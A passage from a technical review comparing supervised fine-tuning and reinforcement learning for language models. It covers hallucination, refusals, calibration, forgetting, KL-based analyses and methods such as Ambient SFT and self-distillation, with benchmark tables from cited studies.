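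| Training answers | Claims supported, varied subjects (%) | Claims supported, biographies (%) | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6 | 36.0 | 5,061 | 4 |
| Written by the base model (FLAME) | 73.0 | 34.0 | 5,066 | 6 |
| Base model's answers, checked against Wikipedia | 80.1 | 42.3 | 3,663 | 6 |
| Original, minus low-probability claims (UNIT) | 81.2 | 45.1 | 5,043 | 3 |
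| Recall Rewrite | 84.2 | 56.2 | 2,561 | 252 |

The base model's own answers didn't help, because they contained hallucinations too. Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable text, but the model refused to write half the biographies and stated about half as many true facts. By the table's figures, Recall Rewrite cut false claims in the biographies from about 9,000 to 2,000. UNIT cut them only to about 6,100, but lost almost no true ones. Becker and colleagues highlight a combined score that rose from 34.1 to 76.4 under Recall Rewrite, but this score counts every refusal as a perfect answer.

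General ability barely changed, with an average of 68.9 on four tests compared with 69.8 for standard SFT. But the model refused 30 of IFEval's 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, which require little factual knowledge.

In a separate experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the training answers and kept the same 302 refusals in every set. With all claims known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were correct. This fell to 39.5% with half known and barely changed, to 39.1%, with none known, whereas Gekhman and colleagues saw a steady decline. The number of refused biographies also fell sharply and then levelled off, from 214 to 13 to 4. Kang and colleagues' control suggests this is because a model can learn when to refuse only if the other training answers don't show it stating things it doesn't know. Part of the higher accuracy with all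 claims known probably came from refusing to write about obscure people.

### Examples that models never learn

SFT also leaves some training examples unlearned. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, turned training answers from ten datasets into multiple-choice questions and tested tuned models on them after the loss had levelled off. They counted an example as unlearned if the model never chose the right option in five attempts. On average, 15.3% of examples were unlearned.

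The researchers assigned most of these examples to five causes and tried a remedy for each. The gains are in percentage points of accuracy across several Qwen and LLaMA models, except in the first row, which compares four datasets.

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples | Remedy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the knowledge | 18.7% | Continued pretraining on the missing topics | 7.9 to 8.7 |
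| The answer contradicts what the base model learned | 13.2% | Continued pretraining on verified sources | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| Training examples contradict each other | 14.1% | Remove wrong ones and keep the rest in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Later data overwrites earlier data | 17.4% | Shuffle the data and repeat neglected parts | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Too little training | 14.6% | Add epochs until validation results stop improving | 1.8 to 1.9 |

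The shares add up to 78%, so the other 22% of cases have no stated cause. The gains are also weak evidence for the diagnoses, because they are in overall accuracy and could have come from examples outside the group in question. A multiple-choice test may also miss answers that a model can write but fails to pick from a list.

For missing knowledge, continued pretraining followed by SFT helped more than longer training on a medical dataset. It raised accuracy by 8.3 points, while going from two epochs to ten raised it by 1.2. Xue and colleagues collected about 20 documents on each unknown subject and mixed them with four times as much general text. Such documents state a fact in many ways, whereas an SFT set may state it once.

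When Xue and colleagues applied continued pretraining to a newer model, OLMo2-7B, its scores fell by between 1.2% and 8.1% on all six broad benchmarks. They suggest the model was still adjusting to the new material, but they don't test this.

Gekhman and colleagues' results also complicate the advice to train until the model has learned every example. They imply that when a fact is missing from pretraining, leaving the example unlearned is safer than training for more epochs until the model learns it. Developers therefore need to know why a model hasn't learned an example before they train it for longer.

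### Calibration and the decision to answer

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The model can state its confidence in words, or the probabilities it assigns can imply it. In a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, cited in Stanford lecture slides, larger models were better calibrated.

Pretraining encourages calibration, because the loss is lowest on average when a model gives a probability of 0.3 to a word that follows 30% of the time. SFT uses the same loss, but its targets come from people who know the answers. Leo Gao argued in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) that a model becomes miscalibrated when it imitates someone who knows more than it does. If every training answer begins "The capital is", the model learns to write that opening with near certainty, even when it gives the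 name that follows a probability of only 0.3. The answer then sounds more confident than the model's probabilities justify.

A model's probabilities can also be wrong. Kang and colleagues' second MMLU model gave B and C a probability of about 50% each on unfamiliar questions. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, each of those two is right only 25% of the time.

With RL, developers can set how confident a model must be for answering to score better than abstaining. In one of Kang and colleagues' experiments, a right answer scored 2, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is 2p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.6. The model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also scored −3, guessing could never score worse than abstaining, and the model guessed.

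Long answers need a reward model to judge the facts, and a reward model also has gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained one on GPT-3.5's answers, and it scored unfamiliar claims far too high. They trained another on answers from Llama 2 7B, the base model they were tuning. Llama's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so this reward model learned to score such claims low. The share of true facts in biographies was 47% after SFT, 53% after RL with the first reward model and 64% after RL with the second. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%.

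Released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B suggest that ordinary post-training has a similar effect. In Becker and colleagues' test, the model refused to write 9 of 500 biographies after SFT, 200 after DPO and 229 after RL. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RL. Starting from the same base model, SFT alone reached 47.3% with Recall Rewrite, compared with 37.3% on the unedited answers. Goldberg argued that RL was necessary on the assumption that nobody can tell what a model knows. Developers can now estimate this well enough for SFT to achieve part of what he thought required RL, but they have to repeat the estimate for every new base model.

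## What does a model forget or lose during fine-tuning?

Training on new facts can make a model get old ones wrong, and the damage often extends well beyond facts. Researchers describe three kinds of loss. Catastrophic forgetting is when a model gets worse at things it could do before, typically after training on one narrow task. The alignment tax is the drop in benchmark scores that comes with making a model a more helpful assistant. Loss of diversity is when a model's answers to the same question become more alike. One training run can cause all three, but they need different tests because a model can stay accurate while its answers become less varied.

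### How large the losses can be

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after SFT on 12,000 MMLU questions, using correct answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on held-out MMLU questions rose by 11.1 points, but average accuracy on other tasks, including arithmetic puzzles, competition mathematics and safety tests, fell by 38.5 points. GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores several of the model's responses to a prompt against one another, raised MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points and left accuracy on the other tasks almost unchanged.

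Some of this loss is probably recoverable. The same SFT run cut the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 41.6% to 11.6%, and SFT on arithmetic puzzles cut it to zero. A model that loses every comparison has more likely stopped writing ordinary answers than lost all its knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a little retraining or a well-chosen prompt restored abilities that seemed lost.

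Ouyang and colleagues discussed the alignment tax in the InstructGPT paper, and Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Ambient LLMs*. They tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on about 21,000 examples from Olmo 3's general instruction data, a broad mixture meant to produce a better assistant rather than a single narrow task. The model's IFEval score rose from 45.5 to 76.3, but TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 60.4 to 51.4, competition mathematics from 43.5 to 36.4, and coding from 91.2 to 84.5. On a set ten times as large, training for six epochs instead of two raised IFEval from 71.0 to 80.8 and lowered all seven other scores.

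The clearest count of lost variety comes from RL rather than SFT. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before training and another 16 after, then used a language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, which asks for the smallest difference between two array elements at least a given distance apart, the base model's answers used three strategies, while all 16 answers after RL used the same one. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared among the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

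A model that uses fewer strategies can solve fewer problems when it is given many attempts. On most of the mathematics tests, RL raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt but lowered the share solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL raised both shares, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. The comparison of strategies didn't include a model trained with SFT. In Cheng and colleagues' theoretical analysis, SFT reinforces only the strategies that the training answers use, while RL reinforces every strategy that leads to a right answer. If that holds in practice, the variety of strategies an SFT model uses depends heavily on the variety in its training data.

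### Why imitation can move a model further

A small example helps explain why SFT and RL differ. Suppose a model answers the earlier question about the colour of the sky with "It is blue." 60% of the time, "Blue." 10% of the time and "It is green." 30% of the time. Its developers want a right answer 98% of the time. In their SFT data, the reference answer is always "Blue.", while their RL reward is 1 for either right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The last column gives the KL divergence of the starting model from each result, with the starting model as the first argument.

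| Model | "It is blue." | "Blue." | "It is green." | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| RL, right answers keep their proportions | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| RL, likeliest right answer takes over | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| SFT on "Blue." | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.63 |

All three trained models are right equally often, but SFT moved the model several times as far as RL did. SFT had to make an unlikely answer dominant and suppress a right answer that the model was already likely to give. RL trains on responses the model already gives, so it only had to shift probability away from the wrong answer.

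Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove a general version of this. Discarding a model's wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the right ones gives the distribution closest to the original model among all those that give only right answers. Under idealised conditions, which real networks don't meet exactly, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to that distribution. In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, RL without a penalty for moving away from the starting model ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. This case, shown in the third row of the table, is one way RL can reduce variety while staying fairly close to the original model.

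The result of SFT depends on the data. If six out of seven reference answers had been "It is blue.", the SFT model could have ended up the same as the first RL model.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence also describes what each method minimises. Write π* for the distribution a method aims at and π_θ for the model in training:

SFT minimises KL(π* ‖ π_θ)

RL minimises KL(π_θ ‖ π*)

SFT uses the forward direction, which averages over the reference answers, while RL uses the reverse direction, which averages over the model's own responses, as on-policy distillation does.

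The two methods also have different targets. The statement about RL holds when training includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The target is then

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. RL therefore aims at a reweighted copy of the starting model, while SFT aims at the person or model that wrote the reference answers.

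In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the direction that forgot more depended on how many peaks the model had. They used bell curves, with one peak for old abilities and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, the reverse direction lost more of its overlap with the old peak than the forward direction did, 0.70 compared with 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the usual view that RL should forget more, because matching a target in the forward direction means covering all its peaks, whereas a model can do fairly well in the reverse direction by settling on one peak and abandoning the others. When the model had two peaks, one already near the old peak, the forward direction lost 0.12, while the reverse direction moved the model's other peak to the new task and left the first largely in place.

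A language model presumably resembles the second case, since it can already do many different things. But the simulations are one-dimensional, and when the new task was further away, forgetting began in the reverse direction too.

### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested the idea on real models. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and calls to software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained many models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs SFT and RL reached between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. The RL runs had no explicit KL penalty. As RL raised accuracy on the new task, scores on six older benchmarks hardly moved. SFT reached similar accuracy only by lowering those scores, most sharply after training on mathematics.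 Qwen models of 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when SFT trained them on the chemistry task.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing, and was then tuned to tell whether handwritten digits were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. The researchers measured forgetting on the clothing pictures. The KL divergence between the original and the tuned network, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

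The figure for the language models was 71%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) quotes the 96% figure in its account of the study, but that figure comes from the digit experiment.

Two further experiments on digits support a causal link. In the first, the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions. A network trained on these labels with SFT forgot less than one trained with RL. In the second, SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network led to about as much forgetting as RL. On the chemistry task, they separated two features of RL, training on the model's own responses and making wrong responses less likely, and found that the first was the one that mattered. An algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while one that made another model's wrong answers less likely behaved like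 SFT.

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other tasks and models. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting in most cases. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, usually learned the new task less well but also forgot little.

However, they found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of only 0.52 in models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. This may partly reflect the method, which pooled two models and three tasks with divergences from 0.4 to more than 1,250 and assumed a linear relationship. But even within a single task, higher divergence did not always mean more forgetting. After training on MMLU, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks if it had learned from its own filtered answers and 28.9 if it had learned from the larger model's answers, although its divergence was lower in the first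 case (39.3 against 48.4).

The loss from training on the model's own answers is surprising, since filtered answers from the starting model are close to the ideal data in the proof. Such a data set is collected only once, though, and the model trains on the same few samples repeatedly. It may have overfitted to them, especially since its learning rate was 0.0001, about three times the best rate O'Neill and colleagues found for full fine-tuning. GRPO's divergence on the same task was only 4.1.

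RL can also cause forgetting. Cheng and colleagues found that RL on mathematics lowered some unrelated scores, and that with the same data, many scores rose in one of Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3 12B but fell in the other. After SFT on solutions written by Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse on everything outside the training domain, while the Qwen student improved on some knowledge and planning tests and beat the RL models on GPQA Diamond. They attribute the difference to the Qwen student's similarity to its teacher, which fits the KL account. But Gemma had already been through post-training, so it may also have had more abilities to lose.

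### How one answer changes the others

A change in the answers to one kind of question can damage the answers to another because the same weights produce both. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this one update at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies their method to models that refuse harmless requests, gives the basic formula for a single output token. If a model takes one training step on prompt x with answer y, its log-probabilities on another prompt x′ change by approximately

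Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

- **G** is the gap between the model's current probabilities for x and the training answer.
- **K** measures how strongly a change in the weights that affects x also affects x′. If the network processes the two prompts in unrelated ways, K is close to zero and little carries over.
- **A** converts the changes in the scores for x′ into changes in log-probability. Since probabilities add up to 1, raising one answer lowers others.

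When an image classifier learns that a picture shows a 4, it also becomes more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

Training a language model on one answer also makes rewordings of that answer more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that some hallucinations arise in the same way, when a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned from the answer to another. That would explain the borrowed phrases that Ghosh and colleagues found.

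The analysis also covers training that lowers the probability of some answers, as DPO and many RL algorithms do. Suppose four answers have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step pushes down the last one. The step lowers that answer's score and raises each of the other scores in proportion to that answer's probability, the reverse of an ordinary SFT step. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.002. The second and third answers become less likely even though the step didn't push them down directly, and the top answer gains the probability that the other three lose.

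Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), it gets stronger as the rejected answer gets less likely. The effect explains why running DPO for too long on answers from another source can make even the preferred answers less likely. It could also make the model's answers less varied. Training on the model's own recent answers should help, since those are rarely so unlikely.

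### Can style alone cause forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal acknowledge that they can't explain why a large shift on a new task disrupts old abilities. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, using a classifier simple enough to analyse exactly. The right answer to each question is one of two meanings, and each meaning can take several forms, just as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" mean the same. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers that are always right but favour certain forms, while RL rewards any form with the right meaning.

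For a given question, SFT and RL shift the classifier's scores for meaning in the same direction, but they affect form differently. Under RL, the classifier starts with no preference among forms and never develops one. Under SFT, it learns the preference in the training answers and, because it learns from the new task's typical questions, ties that preference to features of those questions. The score for a favoured form can then outweigh the score for the right meaning, including on questions from an earlier task that the classifier used to answer perfectly.

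Liang and colleagues prove that this happens for a limited period of training if the new questions differ on average from a neutral centre and the preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. With small enough steps and enough further training, the errors disappear. They also simulated training on eight tasks in a row. When they averaged each update over 10,000 questions, RL caused no forgetting at any learning rate, while SFT always caused some. The gap closed when they removed either the preference for certain forms or the difference between tasks. When each update used a single question, RL also caused forgetting, but less than SFT.

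This agrees with the digit experiment, where two equally correct sets of labels caused different amounts of forgetting, and with the finding that training a model on its own responses protects it from forgetting. The study also shows that harmless-looking habits of wording alone can cause substantive errors. But the proof covers a classifier that produces a single token and can't change how it represents a question, so it doesn't establish that the same process causes most forgetting in language models.

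### Replaying old data and staying close

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing earlier training data into the new training set. Daras and colleagues adapted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to five new kinds of text, with and without some of its original web text. Replay barely affected how well the model learned the new material. The loss was 0.79 instead of 0.80 on Python code and 1.99 instead of 2.01 on news. This comparison measured only the new domains, so it doesn't show how much forgetting replay prevents. Replay also requires the old data, which many developers don't release along with a model's weights.

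Other remedies limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but the model learned the new task less well, even with more epochs. L2-SP adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. A distillation penalty, like the one Kaplan and colleagues used to preserve known facts, discourages changes to the model's next-token probabilities. Both penalties can limit learning too much, because they keep the model close to a starting model that is worse at the new task.

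Ambient SFT, the method that Daras and colleagues introduced in November 2026, weakens the distillation penalty in a particular way. It compares the two models at a high temperature, a setting that flattens a probability distribution:

p_T(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/T)

At a temperature T of 1, nothing changes. As T rises, the probabilities become more equal. The loss for each token is

−log p_θ(y) + λ · KL( p_T,base ‖ p_T,θ )

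The first term is ordinary SFT on the reference token y. The second compares the flattened probabilities of the frozen base model with those of the model in training, and λ sets its weight. In the sky example, the starting model and the SFT model differ by 2.63 at the ordinary temperature but only about 0.51 at a temperature of 2.5. The penalty therefore leaves the model freer to change its preferred answer, but still discourages it from making the base model's other answers extremely unlikely. If T is very large, the penalty vanishes, leaving ordinary SFT.

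The researchers applied the ordinary loss in 75% of updates and the temperature penalty in the rest, which made training about 10% slower. The table compares the methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, again with about 21,000 examples. The last column shows the average relative change on eight benchmarks, including five that are not in the table.

| Training | IFEval | TriviaQA | Competition maths | Average change from standard SFT |
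|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.9 | 45.6 | 33.8 | +9.0% |
| Standard SFT | 58.8 | 36.3 | 24.3 | – |
| L2-SP | 41.8 | 45.6 | 35.0 | +15.3% |
| Distillation penalty at temperature 1 | 49.2 | 43.8 | 35.1 | +17.0% |
| Ambient SFT | 52.3 | 43.8 | 40.4 | +20.3% |
| Ambient SFT, separate temperature for each data source | 58.2 | 42.8 | 40.9 | +21.1% |

Ambient SFT's 21% gain over standard SFT is in an average score across eight benchmarks. Seven of them measure something other than instruction following, so even the base model, before any fine-tuning, scores 9% higher than standard SFT. L2-SP gains 15% while hardly teaching the model to follow instructions. A better argument for Ambient SFT is the model in the last row, which nearly matches standard SFT on IFEval and keeps most of the base model's factual knowledge.

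The advantage was smaller in larger Qwen models, at 8% to 10% with a single temperature. On reasoning data, Ambient SFT improved a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model by 3.5% on average. L2-SP stopped that model from learning to reason, and it scored 9.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 39.8% after standard SFT.

### Training on the model's own answers

If on-policy data protects a model, developers can try to make SFT more on-policy. Chen and colleagues had Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters write new answers at the start of every epoch, then trained them on the correct ones. The models did at least as well on the new task as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. Generating answers once per epoch is much more efficient than generating them at every step, but the method has the same limits as other forms of rejection sampling.

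Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, uses demonstrations and needs no reward. One model plays two roles:

1. The student receives only the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, receives the question with a demonstration and an instruction to give an answer of its own.
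3. At each token of the student's answer, the program compares the two sets of next-token probabilities and moves the student's towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's, so both improve together.

The method relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On a test of software tool calls, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and all of them with the matching one. The teacher's output also stayed closer to the original model's than an SFT-trained model's output did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models the demonstration's influence on the teacher as a single number from 0 to 1. At 0, the teacher is only an average of past students, so its output contains nothing new for the student to learn.

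On tool use, chemistry and medicine, SDFT taught the new task better than SFT without a significant drop on older benchmarks. When the researchers trained one model on the three tasks in turn, it lost much of each skill under SFT once the next task began, but kept the skills under SDFT. After training on facts about natural disasters in 2025, the SDFT model answered 89% of direct questions completely correctly and 98% of questions that depended on the facts indirectly, compared with 80% on both for the SFT model.

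The medical training data contained answers but no chains of thought. SFT on this data taught the reasoning model Olmo 3 7B Think to imitate brief answers, which lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by about 29%. SDFT instead raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

In theory, SDFT should use reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice. Training on fixed answers from the same teacher did worse than SDFT. Whether the model trains on its own text or the teacher's therefore seems to matter more than the direction of the KL divergence.

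On-policy distillation can also be used after SFT to recover lost abilities. The tuned model answers general prompts, and the original model supervises those answers. When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested this, it restored some of the lost abilities but not all.

SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It also needs a capable model. On the chemistry task, it scored lower than SFT when the model had 3 billion parameters, but four points higher at 7 billion and seven points higher at 14 billion. The student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text", although it has seen no text, and the researchers suppress these by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. They also had difficulty using SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. Staying close to the original model protects what it can already do,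 but makes it harder to change the model's behavior substantially.

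## Does supervised fine-tuning memorise where reinforcement learning generalises?

A model can keep everything it knew before fine-tuning and still fail to use a new skill on problems that differ in kind from its training examples, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) problems. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found that SFT made a model worse at OOD versions of two tasks, while RL made it better. Their title became a common summary of how the two methods differ, and the paper drew several detailed replies in 2026.

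### A card game and a walk through a city

Chu and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. In their card game, the model receives four cards and must combine their values, using each once, to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. For example, with a 2, a 4, a 6 and a king, 10 + 6 + 4 × 2 works under the training rule and 13 × 2 − 6 + 4 works under the new one.

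In the other task, the model followed written directions through real streets, choosing an action at each step. It trained on compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". The RL runs started from a model that had already received some SFT. A program checked each answer, and the model could revise it after seeing the result.

The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

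| Task | Start | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL also worked better when the pictures changed, such as when the model was trained on black suits and tested on red ones. But in the card game, its gains under the new rule were small, and the model still failed at least 85% of the time.

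When the rule changed, accuracy fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. Guessing among a handful of permitted actions would score well above 1.3%, so the model probably kept giving compass directions. Every SFT example used the same rule, and a model can fit such data even if its answers don't depend on the rule it is given. The drop shows a serious failure to follow instructions, but it doesn't show that the model could no longer navigate. Nor does it directly measure memorisation, which Chu and colleagues define as producing near-exact copies of training examples.

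More varied prompts are an obvious remedy, and Yu and colleagues describe work that uses them to keep models from relying on surface wording. But the RL model was also trained on a single rule and did better than the SFT model under the new one, so SFT had a real disadvantage on this data.

### Training on mathematics, testing elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, studied the question using ordinary benchmarks instead of games. They tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that gains in mathematics transferred to other subjects more consistently in models trained with RL than in those trained with SFT. The models also differed in size, data and starting point, so the researchers added a controlled experiment.

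They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in two ways. For SFT, they used chains of thought written by Qwen3-32B, keeping only those that ended in a correct answer. For RL, they rewarded the model for its own correct answers. Each figure below is an average over four tests.

| Type of test | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
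| Non-reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

SFT did transfer to other kinds of reasoning. The score on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, rose from 42.6 to 55.9, and a planning test rose from 10.7 to 68.6, although coding fell from 29.7 to 21.9. Performance suffered on the non-reasoning tests, which include IFEval and questions about a conversation.

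One score in that group, the SFT model's 2.3% on HaluEval, looks wrong. In HaluEval, the model judges, yes or no, whether an answer contains made-up information, so guessing should get about half right. A later replication with one pass of SFT on similar data scored 76.0%. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't read most of the responses. Without HaluEval, SFT still lowers the non-reasoning average from 49.0 to 27.4, while RL raises it to 57.4.

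Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

transferability index = 100 × (relative gain elsewhere) / (relative gain in mathematics)

On non-reasoning tests, the index is −41 for SFT and +29 for RL. Its sign is informative, but its size can mislead because the formula divides by the model's gain in mathematics. A second SFT model, trained on answers written without a thinking stage, averaged 45.2 on the other reasoning tests, almost the same as the first. Its index on those tests was +742, compared with +69 for the first, because it had gained much less in mathematics.

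### The SFT loss written as a policy gradient

Some researchers think the problem lies in the loss itself. The basic RL update, called a policy gradient, raises the log-probability of each sampled response y in proportion to its reward r:

∇J = E over y ~ π_θ [ r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

SFT doesn't sample. Its update for a prompt x with reference answer y* is simply ∇ log π_θ(y* | x). It can be rewritten as an average over the model's own responses by counting only the responses that equal y* and dividing by how often the model gives them:

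∇ log π_θ(y* | x) = E over y ~ π_θ [ ( 1[y = y*] / π_θ(y | x) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ]

The term 1[y = y*] is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. SFT is therefore equivalent to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for the exact reference answer, multiplied by the inverse of that answer's probability. An answer with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. On this view, SFT generalises badly because it puts very large weights on answers to which the model assigns low probability.

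The weight exactly offsets the rarity of an answer, so every reference answer counts once. A model gives an answer with a probability of 0.01 about once in 100 samples, and multiplying that probability by its weight of 100 gives 1, the same as for an answer with a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 2. A tiny probability also doesn't make the update unstable, because the upward push on a token's score is 1 − p, which can't exceed 1.

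The derivation does show that SFT learns from unlikely answers and RL hardly does. With the same exact-match reward, RL would raise a one-token answer's score by p(1 − p) on average, which is a hundredth of the SFT push when the answer's probability p is 0.01. Whether the larger push helps depends on the answer. If the answer contains a step the model needs and doesn't know, SFT can teach it immediately, while RL needs about 100 samples on average to produce it once. If the answer is a mistake, or an odd wording of something the model already says well, SFT makes an unnecessary change to the model.

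Dynamic fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues proposed in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2026), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability for that token:

L = − Σ stop(p_t) · log p_t

Here p_t is the probability of reference token t, and "stop" means training treats the multiplier as a constant. The push on each token becomes p(1 − p), as it would under RL with an exact-match reward. The table applies this to the answer "Blue." from the earlier worked example, plus a very unlikely token for comparison.

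| Reference token | Probability | Push under SFT | Push under dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| End marker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "Blue" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Full stop | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Unlikely token | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

SFT's largest updates come from the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Dynamic fine-tuning barely updates the model on those tokens, and its largest updates come from tokens with a probability of about 50%.

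The derivation concerns whole answers, but the method has to work token by token. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, and multiplying the update by that would stop training. Dynamic fine-tuning also keeps the exact-match reward, so unlike RL with a good checker, it still can't accept a right answer that is worded differently, and this difference may matter more than the weight.

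Yu and colleagues point out that probability alone can't distinguish a hard but important step from a plain error, since both can have low probability. Some methods respond by training only on high-probability tokens, while others do the opposite and train only on the tokens with the highest loss. A method called RankTuner gives more weight to tokens that are improbable even though the model was confident about what should come next.

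Which approach works better could depend on the quality of the training data. Wu and colleagues used mathematics solutions of uneven quality, and a method that gives less weight to tokens the model finds unlikely has an obvious advantage on such data. In a later test, ordinary SFT on one such dataset lowered a model's scores even in mathematics.

### Stopping too early

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran that later test in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, and argue that earlier studies often stopped training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct chains of thought from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, their results resembled those of Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics, small ones in science and a loss on IFEval. They then trained for eight epochs and tested the model along the way. The table gives averages over three training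 runs.

| Epochs | AIME 2024 | Coding | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| ¼ | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 14,100 |
| 8 | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

Most scores fell sharply at first, recovered, and ended above the base model's. The paper's main science result is a rise on GPQA Diamond from 44.1% to 63.3% after training on only mathematics, although its other tables list the starting score as 41.8%.

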